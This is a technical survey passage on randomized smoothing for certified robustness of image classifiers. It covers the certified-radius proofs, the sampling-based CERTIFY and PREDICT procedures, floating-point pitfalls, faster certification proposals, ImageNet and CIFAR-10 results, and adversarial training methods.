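*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses this form of the lemma as a starting point for smoothing forecasts. The last step applies the chain rule. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is at most 1, or 1/σ in the original units.

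The argument applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to an infinitesimal shift at every point on the way from x to x + δ. This also explains why Φ⁻¹ appears in the formula. Under the worst-case classifier, the probability of the top class falls along the curve Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is flat near 1 and steep near one half, and applying Φ⁻¹ makes it linear in ‖δ‖.

Without that rescaling, the certificate is weaker. Salman and colleagues prove that ĥ is √(2/π)-Lipschitz at σ = 1, which bounds its slope by about 0.80. With this constant, even a unanimous vote has a radius of only ½√(π/2), or about 0.63σ, whereas the radius from the rescaled version has no upper limit. In a close two-way vote, the plain version gives half the radius of the rescaled one, although Salman and colleagues say the two agree when the gap between p_A and p_B is small. They do agree if one first subtracts ½ from h, which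 leaves the slope of ĥ unchanged and halves the bound on it to 1/√(2π). A unanimous vote then has a radius of about 1.25σ.

Levine and colleagues derived the Lipschitz property differently, directly from the Gaussian form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That lemma covers functions that output 0 or 1, including random ones, but their scores could be any numbers from 0 to 1. They therefore replaced a score of 0.7, for example, with a weighted coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The average over both the coin and the noise equals the original average, so the lemma applies and gives the lower and upper bounds on the score at x + δ. Taking Φ⁻¹ of each gives the 1/σ bound.

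Levine and colleagues applied the Lipschitz argument to saliency maps, which score each pixel's influence on a network's decision. Unlike class probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 1, but the argument still holds. If two pixels have smoothed scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their order is guaranteed to stay the same within an L2 distance of (σ/2)(1.28 − 0.25), about 0.51σ. Levine and colleagues use such comparisons to certify how many of the K most influential pixels must remain in the top K after an attack. If the attack can't reverse the order of the pixels originally ranked i-th and (2K − i)-th, at least i of the top K stay. To leave fewer than i, an attacker would have to lift at least K − i + 1 outsiders into the top K, and the lowest-ranked of these would have started below position 2K − i.

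Brau and colleagues use the same property to compare smoothing with networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. For such a network, the certified radius is the prediction's lead divided by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. For smoothing, the divisor is 2/σ rather than √2/σ because the Lipschitz bound applies to each score separately, so one score can fall at the maximum rate while another rises at it, as happens with the two half-spaces of Theorem 2. The designed network computes its lead in one forward pass, whereas smoothing needs a forward pass for every draw of noise.

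## Estimating the certificate by sampling

The radius formula requires the top-class probability p_A, which is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. For a neural network, p_A is the Gaussian probability of a region in as many as 150,528 dimensions, whose boundary depends on millions of weights. Numerical integration on a grid is infeasible because even two points per coordinate would require 2^150,528 evaluations of f.

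Sampling can estimate the probability p that f returns a given label on a noisy copy of the input. Over n independent noisy copies, the fraction that receive the label has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which does not depend on the dimension. For p = 0.99 and n = 100,000, the standard error is about 0.0003.

Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that allow for this sampling error. PREDICT returns the label of the smoothed classifier g, and CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. Both abstain when the votes are inconclusive. The user chooses the failure probability α for each, which Cohen and colleagues mostly set to 0.001.

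### PREDICT

PREDICT has three steps:

1. Draw n noise vectors from N(0, σ²I), run f on each noisy copy of x, and count the labels.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly. If it is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

At α = 0.001, when two labels share 100 votes, the leading label needs at least 67 for a decisive result. With 10,000 votes, it needs about 51.7%.

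PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α (Proposition 1). For this to happen, such a label must have the highest count and also pass the test. Hung and Fithian proved in 2019 that, when such a label has the highest count, it passes with probability at most α. The guarantee covers only agreement with g, which may itself misclassify the image.

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

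| Votes per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes and 15 seconds with 10,000. The extra votes helped little, because g mislabels most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at n = 100.

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain much more often. In the stop-sign example with σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1.00 is within the certified radius of 1.163 but can cut the vote for "stop" to 62.8%. With 100 votes, PREDICT would then abstain about three times in four. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. For example, the winner would keep at least 75% of a two-way vote within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), or about 0.83.

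### CERTIFY

CERTIFY needs a lower bound on p_A as well as the winning label, and it collects two separate samples:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the guess ĉ_A.
2. Draw n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes k for ĉ_A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p_low on the probability of ĉ_A from k, n and α.
4. If p_low is above ½, return ĉ_A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

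The first sample is separate because the confidence bound is valid only if the label is chosen without looking at the votes used to compute the bound. Suppose two labels each have probability ½. If the leader were picked from the main sample, an unusually high vote count for either label could produce a false certificate, which would double the failure probability. With a separate first sample, only an unusually high count for the chosen label can do so.

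A wrong guess in step 1 rarely causes a false certificate. A label that isn't the most likely one has probability at most ½, so its lower bound exceeds ½ with probability at most α. CERTIFY therefore almost always abstains, though a better guess might have produced a certificate.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, published in 1934. This bound, p_low, is the value of p at which a binomial count from n trials has probability exactly α of being k or more. At any smaller p, that probability is less than α. The bound therefore exceeds the true probability only when the count falls in an upper tail with total probability at most α. Equivalently, p_low is the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

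CERTIFY sets the runner-up probability p_B to 1 − p_low, as in a two-way vote, instead of estimating it separately. This leaves all of α for one bound, but it also means that CERTIFY abstains whenever the winner lacks a majority. For example, a vote of 40% to 20% gets no certificate, although the theorem gives it a radius of 0.29σ. Cohen and colleagues found that this matters little in practice, because most of the votes that don't go to the winner go to a single rival.

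Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 votes agree and α = 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.9890, and Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 2.29σ. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ. Sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2% here.

### What the failure probability covers

α bounds the probability of failure over the random noise drawn in one run of CERTIFY on one input. With probability at least 1 − α, the run either abstains or returns a true statement about g (Proposition 2). If the statement is true, no attack within the radius can change g's label, so α is not an attacker's chance of success. The guarantee does not cover a result chosen from several runs. If someone runs CERTIFY ten times on an image with α = 0.001 and keeps the largest radius, the probability that the result is false can be up to about 1%.

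Across a test set, a few certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their published figures "approximate" certified accuracies, and they prove a correction. If CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius above r for a share a of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

(a − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))/(1 − α).

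For a = 49%, m = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 48.0%. The correction does not cover the uncertainty from the choice of the 500 test images. That uncertainty is larger, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

### The ceiling on the radius

The largest radius comes from a unanimous vote. If the true probability is p, then n votes all agree with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, so p_low = α^(1/n) and

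R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is 3.81σ. Even a classifier that returns the same label for every input, and is therefore robust at any distance, gets no larger certificate. The table shows how many unanimous votes each radius requires at α = 0.001.

| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

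Cohen and colleagues state that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 10⁵ samples, which is right only as an order of magnitude. The required number of samples rises steeply with the radius because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), and n samples are too few to rule out a minority vote with probability much smaller than 1/n.

This ceiling is why certified-accuracy curves fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop straight to zero. At σ = 0.50 the ceiling is 1.91, and Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with that noise level had a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at 2.0. The drop doesn't measure how robust the classifier is beyond that point, since with more votes it would occur at a larger radius. Their summary table lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.50, which is an error because that radius is above the ceiling. Their detailed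 results give that figure for σ = 1.00.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The proofs treat pixel values and noise as real numbers, but computers round them to a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that rounding can produce false certificates for other certification methods. For a linear classifier, rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true distance to the boundary. The paper's attack moves an input towards the boundary by almost exactly the computed radius, then tries neighbouring floating-point numbers. When the length of the attacker's perturbation was also computed with ordinary rounding, the attack succeeded on more than half of random linear classifiers and on up to 15% of the images tested against a verified neural network.

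Jin and colleagues handle rounding error with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every operation, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not reliable, because the error depends on the data and the model.

Smoothing is also vulnerable to floating-point rounding, which Voráček and Hein (2022) exploited with a single line of code in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Their base classifier returns 1 if subtracting a = 210/255 from its input and adding it back reproduces the input exactly. In exact arithmetic, it always returns 1. On a computer, it returns 1 almost every time if the input was made by adding noise to a, but only 46% of the time if the input was made by adding noise to 0. The last digits of the noisy number therefore carry information about the original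 pixel value.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, this classifier gets a certified radius of 1.26 around a, or 1.9 if the Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the cruder one in their example. But the smoothed label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away. The theorem depends on the overlap between the two noise distributions, and rounding can destroy that overlap, especially in high dimension. At σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found that most pixel values have another value within 2/255 that could have produced the same noisy number less than 99% of the time. If this holds for 1,536 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from either image is below 0.99^1,536, or about 2 in 10 million.

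They then built a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier using only standard network layers. It has 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company that knew the test set in advance could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network and obtain excellent certificates on that set.

This argument concerns deliberate cheating. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and sound ones, and they could not reproduce an attack on smoothing that Jin and colleagues had reported. They propose a sampling procedure that gives valid certificates in floating-point arithmetic when inputs are restricted to a fixed grid of values, as they are in image files. The procedure assumes only a source of fair coin tosses and runs nearly as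 fast as the usual one, so there is little reason not to use it.

The votes must also be independent, so f's output must not depend on earlier calls. Otherwise, a program could obtain any certificate its author wanted by returning one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards.

### The cost of 100,000 votes, and stopping early

On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a 50-layer network. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Certifying all of them at that speed would have taken about 64 days.

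Much of this effort is unnecessary if the user only wants to know whether an image is robust at one given radius r. It is robust at r if p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), and a few hundred samples may be enough to show this when the vote is lopsided. But recomputing the Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch and stopping as soon as it is high enough raises the failure probability above α, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of samples to push the bound too high.

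*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. In one version, a hypothetical gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if p_A were no higher than the threshold. If p_A is that low, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the image can therefore be certified as soon as the money has grown a thousandfold.

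The betting method needed 531 votes on average to decide whether to certify radius 0.5, against 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. At radius 2 it needed 2,130 against 4,623. Voráček also proved lower bounds on the number of votes that match the performance of these procedures, so better statistical methods alone can save few additional votes on this task. For a fixed number of votes, he gives a confidence interval that is strictly stronger than Clopper–Pearson. All these methods keep the original guarantee, whereas two proposals from 2026 save more by changing the quantity being estimated or the guarantee itself.

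### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the votes on noisy images with a calculation. They run the network once on the clean image and approximate all but its last layer by a linear function near that image. They also treat the last layer's weights as slightly uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A known formula, the Laplace bridge, turns this into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The method draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often the predicted label has the largest entry, and uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that share as p_low in σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

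Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution is much faster than running a network. On an NVIDIA A100, certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. With a compact network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves smoothing's formal guarantees, but the method's confidence bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists. The theorem requires a lower bound on the probability that f itself returns the label under noise. If the Dirichlet distribution overstates that probability, the certificate can be false no matter how many lists one draws.

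The supporting theorem bounds the divergence between the Dirichlet distribution and the one implied by Gaussian logits. It assumes that the logits vary little, and its constant does not enter the certificate. The theorem also does not cover the earlier step of approximating the real network's logits as Gaussian. That step assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 norm of about 28.

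The paper's own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. At σ = 0.5, for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy of 0.8% at radius 0.5, and the new method had 81.1%. Both use the same formula, which requires p_A to be at least 84.1% at this radius. With 100,000 noisy samples, the confidence bound lowers the estimate of p_A by only about 0.4 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. If the two rows describe the same network, the new method certifies about 80% of the images even though their correct labels fall short of the 84.1% threshold under real noise. Even at radius zero, ordinary smoothing classified only 8.4% of the images correctly, against 85.4% for the new method. The new method's certificates therefore cannot describe the majority vote over noisy copies, which is the only classifier the theorem covers.

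### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a test that adds one draw of noise to the input and approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold λ. The method limits how often the test approves an input whose label an attack has changed.

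Setting λ requires a calibration set of n unlabelled images from the same source as future clean inputs. Ordinary smoothing certifies as many of them as it can at the chosen radius r. Only the others can lead to false approvals, so ProxC picks the lowest λ for which

(1 + number of uncertified images approved)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where β is the tolerated rate of false approvals, 5% by default. The right-hand side is smaller than β to allow for attacks. By the same Gaussian argument that gives the certified radius, a perturbation of length r can raise an approval rate from that value to β at most.

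The correction becomes stricter as the radius grows. With σ = 0.5, it lowers the permitted rate from 5% to 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. Since the left-hand side is never below 1/(n + 1), a radius of 0.75 requires about 1,200 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500, and the basic method has no results at that radius. A variant that estimates each calibration image's approval rate from thousands of noise draws does give results there.

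On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of images, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 network runs per image certified 70.1%. ProxC's test takes one run per image, or 51 counting the 50 used to choose the label by vote. A second mode, which computes the full certificate only for images the test rejects, approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs per image. This is higher than for smoothing alone because the test approves some images that smoothing would not certify.

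Ordinary smoothing guarantees that for every input, a false certificate has probability at most α over the noise. ProxC's limit is an average over inputs, calibration sets and noise, so a vulnerable image may pass the test almost every time, and rare classes may have error rates well above 5%. The limit is also measured as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. If the test approves 56% of inputs, false approvals amounting to 5% of all inputs would be about 9% of those approved.

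The guarantee also requires that future clean inputs resemble the calibration set, that the network was not trained on that set, and that the attacker cannot predict the noise or choose which clean images to submit. The attacker may still choose any perturbation within the radius. The guarantee suits tasks such as auditing a large dataset, where a known error rate is acceptable, but it gives little protection against someone who can search for a vulnerable image and submit it.

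## The first tight certificates on ImageNet, 2019

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is valid for any base classifier, but it is only useful if the classifier still classifies images correctly under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on noisy images for each noise level. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and ran CERTIFY on every hundredth validation image, 500 in all. For CIFAR-10, they used a 110-layer ResNet and ran CERTIFY on all 10,000 test images. Each image got 100,000 votes, with a failure probability α of 0.001.

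### Training on noisy images

In high dimension, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie at a distance close to σ√d from it. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, almost every copy is at a distance between 26 and 29 from the original. Noisy images therefore occupy a region that hardly overlaps with the region of natural images. A network trained only on clean images gets no examples from the noisy region, so there is no reason to expect it to label noisy images correctly.

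The remedy, which they took from Lecuyer and colleagues, is to add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images and otherwise train as usual. Cohen and colleagues justify it with a short calculation. Ideally, training would maximize

Σ ln P[f(xᵢ + ε) = cᵢ],

where cᵢ is the correct label of the training image xᵢ and ε is the noise. The probability is an average over the noise of a quantity that equals 1 when f is right and 0 when it is wrong. Gradient methods cannot use a quantity that jumps like this, so one replaces it with s, the softmax score that the network gives the correct label. The objective is then approximately Σ ln E[s(xᵢ + ε)]. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

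Σ ln E[s(xᵢ + ε)] ≥ Σ E[ln s(xᵢ + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy images. Ordinary training on these images minimizes that loss, so it raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal objective.

Even the ideal objective rewards accuracy under noise rather than a large radius. Raising p_A from 0.98 to 0.999 adds only 0.019 to the logarithm but increases the radius by more than 1σ. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.52 adds twice as much to the logarithm but increases the radius by only 0.05σ. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius could work better, and later methods did improve on their training.

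The training noise should match the noise used for voting. With the voting noise fixed at σ = 0.50, Cohen and colleagues found that training at any other level lowered certified accuracy on both datasets. Too little training noise seemed to do more damage than too much. A user who wants a different σ therefore needs to train a new network, which took about three days on four graphics cards for ImageNet.

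Image networks usually standardize their input by subtracting the dataset's mean colour and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before standardizing, so their radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. If they had standardized first, a radius of 1 would have meant a change of only about 0.225 in the original image.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

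The table gives the certified accuracy at each L2 radius. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images).

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

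Random guessing would be right on 0.1% of images. For a little under half of the images, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can make the σ = 0.25 classifier give a wrong label, up to the small sampling error that CERTIFY allows. A perturbation of length 0.5 could change one colour value by half its range, or a thousand values by 4 levels each. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over all 150,528 values, a perturbation of length 1.0 changes each one by less than one level.

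Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers standard accuracy by 23 percentage points, but it also lowers the share of votes the correct label needs to certify a given radius. For radius 0.5, that share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.50 and 69.1% at σ = 1.00. Among the images that each classifier labels correctly, about 73% reach radius 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and about 86% at σ = 1.00. This increase doesn't make up for the lost accuracy, so the σ = 0.25 classifier certifies the most images at radius 0.5. It can't certify any at radius 1.0, because its sampling ceiling is 0.95.

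Cohen and colleagues summarize these results by the best certified accuracy at each radius: 49% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single classifier achieves all four. The σ = 1.00 network, which gets the 12% at radius 3.0, gets only 38% at radius 0.5. The summary table misprints σ at radius 2.0 as 0.50 instead of 1.00, which makes the standard accuracy of the best classifier at that radius look 13 points higher than it was.

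The detailed table that Cohen and colleagues published with their code differs from the one in the paper by one percentage point in two places. For σ = 0.50, it gives 38% at radius 1.0 and 28% at radius 1.5, while the paper gives 37% and 29%. Differences of this size mean little because the standard error with 500 images is about two points.

The better theorem was probably the main cause of the progress over PixelDP. In the abstract of their conference talk, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 57/255, or about 0.22. Lecuyer and colleagues had certified the same 59% only at radius 0.09, with a network of similar standard accuracy and about the same noise. Because the two groups used different networks, Cohen and colleagues' comparison of all three bounds on the same votes from the σ = 0.25 classifier is a more direct test. Their bound certified more images than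 either of the older ones. PixelDP's bound cannot exceed 0.57σ, which is 0.14 here, so it certifies nothing at radius 0.5. The Rényi bound of Li and colleagues can reach 0.5, but it requires a little over 99% of the votes, while Cohen and colleagues' exact bound requires 97.7%.

The choice of α matters much less. Certified accuracy hardly changed when Cohen and colleagues varied α. Making α a hundred times smaller lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

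They also trained a network of the same architecture on clean images and attacked it with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under attack. This comparison is biased against smoothing, because no attack can lower the certified accuracy, while a better attack might further lower the undefended network's accuracy.

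### CIFAR-10 and the effect of resolution

On CIFAR-10 Cohen and colleagues also tried a lower noise level, σ = 0.12, and reported smaller radii.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

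The figures at the right of this table are weaker than they look. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a classifier that returns "cat" for every image is correct on 10% of the test set, and it keeps that 10% at every radius because no perturbation can change its answer. At radius 1.5, the σ = 0.50 network scores below 10%, and the σ = 1.00 network scores only four points above it.

At radius 1.0, the best certified accuracy is 37% on ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is the harder dataset. This is partly because ImageNet images have higher resolution. The formula for the radius does not contain the dimension, but a larger image remains recognizable under more noise. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a hummingbird at σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to make out at 224 × 224 pixels and hard at 56 × 56.

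They also prove a version of this claim (Proposition 7). Given a smoothed classifier for small images with noise level σ, they construct one for images with twice the width and height. The new classifier adds noise at level 2σ, averages every 2 × 2 square of pixels, and gives the resulting small image to the old base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the base classifier still receives noise at level σ. The votes are therefore the same, but the radius formula now uses 2σ, so the certified radius is twice as large.

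The doubled radius gives no extra protection against a perturbation that changes every colour value by the same amount. The larger image has four times as many values, so a perturbation with the same change per value is also twice as long. Image size also affects the comparison between the datasets, since a perturbation of length 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 4.6 levels, seven times as much as on ImageNet.

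### Comparison with other certified defences

Smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, so Cohen and colleagues had nothing to compare it with there. On smaller images, they compared it with three other methods, using networks that the methods' developers had supplied.

The strongest competitor was the 2018 method of Wong, Kolter and two co-authors, which Li and colleagues had also used as their benchmark. Kolter also co-wrote the smoothing paper. The 2018 method is conservative and includes its own training procedure. The largest network Wong's group had released was a small residual network for CIFAR-10, in three versions trained for different attack sizes. The released code only checks whether an image is robust at a given radius, so Cohen and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius that passed.

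Cohen and colleagues first compared smoothing, using a much larger base classifier, with three versions of the method from Wong's group. Smoothing had the higher certified accuracy at every radius. (The main text gives the larger network 110 layers, but the appendix gives it 20.) That result partly reflects the network's size, though being able to use a large network is one of smoothing's advantages. In a second comparison, smoothing used the same small architecture as Wong's group and still had the higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the older method's training, which constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero, while a base classifier for smoothing can use its full capacity. Smoothing may have done worse at the smallest radii because they ran it at a single noise level against three versions of the older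 method, and less noise usually helps at small radii.

The other two comparisons are less informative. Tsuzuku and colleagues had trained a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Zhang and colleagues had developed a way to certify networks that had not been trained for robustness, and here it was applied to a plain seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. A smoothed 20-layer residual network had higher certified accuracy than both. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed network was larger in each comparison. On SVHN it was deeper, with 20 layers against 16, but the layers of Tsuzuku's network were four times the usual width, so Tsuzuku's network may well have had more weights. In the comparison with Zhang's method, the smoothed network had both a better architecture and training designed for the task, so the result does not show which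 certification method is better.

All three competitors give deterministic certificates, whereas each certificate from smoothing may be false with probability up to 0.001. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that is at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points, which is far too few to affect the comparison. The difference in computation is more serious. A network from Wong's group labels an image in one pass, while a smoothed classifier needs a hundred or more passes to label an image and 100,000 to certify it.

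### Attacking beyond the certified radius

The certificate is exact only for linear base classifiers, so a smoothed neural network should be robust somewhat beyond its certified radius R. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking their σ = 0.25 ImageNet classifier. For images that it classified correctly and certified, this time with α = 0.01, they searched for a perturbation that changed the smoothed label. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

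The attack was a form of projected gradient descent. At each of 20 steps, it drew 1,000 noise vectors, computed the direction in which the base classifier's loss on the noisy copies rose fastest, and moved the image a distance of 0.1 in that direction. If the perturbation exceeded the limit, the attack scaled it back.

For the 53% of images on which the attack succeeded, the nearest adversarial example is at most 2R away, so the certificate covers at least half of the true robust radius. Some of the remaining 47% may be robust at 2R, but the attack was not strong, so its failure does not establish this. The attack raised the average loss over noisy copies of the image, whereas changing the smoothed label requires changing the majority vote. A few copies that the network already mislabels can account for much of the average loss, and raising their loss further does not change any votes. Cohen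 and colleagues note this mismatch and leave better attacks to others.

Some of the slack also comes from sampling rather than the theorem. With 100,000 votes and α = 0.01, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 3.91σ, which is 0.98 for this classifier. When the vote on an image is unanimous, the number of votes limits R, and the theorem might give a much larger radius if p_A were known exactly. An attack that fails at 1.5R on such an image may still be inside the radius the theorem would guarantee.

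## Raising certified L2 accuracy, 2019 to 2026

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is the largest that can be certified from a given two-way vote, so later work on L2 certificates tried to improve the vote. Some groups trained base classifiers to label noisy copies more consistently, and others removed most of the noise before classifying. More recent work varies σ from input to input.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

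Cohen and colleagues had left the design of a better attack on smoothed classifiers to others. Salman and colleagues provided one in the same 2019 paper that gave the shorter proof of the radius. Let s(x′ + η) be the softmax score of the correct label on a noisy copy of the altered image x′, where η is the noise. Their attack, SmoothAdv, searches within a fixed L2 distance of x for the x′ that maximizes

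−ln E[s(x′ + η)].

Cohen and colleagues' attack had maximized E[−ln s(x′ + η)]. Moving the logarithm outside the average changes how much each noisy copy influences the attack. With two labels, a small change in the network's raw scores for one copy affects the earlier loss in proportion to 1 − s and the new loss in proportion to s(1 − s). A copy that the network already mislabels, with s = 0.01, had about twice the influence of a copy with s = 0.5 under the earlier loss, but has about one twenty-fifth under the new one. The new attack therefore concentrates on copies whose labels it can still change.

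The average has no closed form. Salman and colleagues draw m noise vectors and follow the gradient of

−ln[(1/m) Σ s(x′ + ηᵢ)].

This estimate is biased, because the logarithm of a sample average does not on average equal the logarithm of the true average, but the bias shrinks as m grows. They also tried an unbiased estimate of the gradient of E[s(x′ + η)], the average of η·s(x′ + η)/σ², which does not require the network's gradient. Attacks using this estimate were weak, probably because it varies too much from sample to sample. With the biased estimate and m = 1, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, but it improved as m increased, up to about m = 128.

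The training procedure runs a few steps of the attack on each image, adds the same m noise vectors to the altered image, and trains the network to label the noisy copies correctly. CERTIFY is unchanged, since the theorem holds for any base classifier. Adversarially training the base classifier without accounting for smoothing gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, with the ResNet-50 architecture that Cohen and colleagues used, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0, and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. The new CIFAR-10 networks' certified accuracy was higher than the old networks' accuracy under the SmoothAdv attack, so the new networks must actually be more robust.

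These are the best results at each radius from many networks. The CIFAR-10 grid has up to 640 combinations of settings, and choosing the best ones on the test set inflates the figures slightly. The ImageNet networks used one or two attack steps and only one noise vector per image (m = 1). The two losses are identical at m = 1, so the corrected loss cannot explain the ImageNet gain, which came from training on adversarial examples computed with noise already added.

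More data helped at small radii. Salman and colleagues pre-trained CIFAR-10 networks on ImageNet and also used unlabelled images, which a trained network had labelled. Together these methods raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25 and from 58% to 63% at 0.5, but at radius 1.0 they did no better than SmoothAdv alone.

### Training for radius or consistency

Running an attack on every training image is slow. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius itself into the loss instead. An image fails to be certified at radius r either because the smoothed classifier mislabels it or because the label is correct but the radius is too small. MACER uses the usual cross-entropy loss for mislabelled images. For correctly labelled ones, it adds

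λ · max(r + γ − R, 0),

where R is the certified radius, γ is a safety margin and λ is at least 1/γ. The penalty is then at least 1 whenever R falls short of r, so it is an upper bound on the error that it replaces. It vanishes once R reaches r + γ. Without that cut-off, training would chase nearly unanimous votes, since the slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 37 at p_A = 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999.

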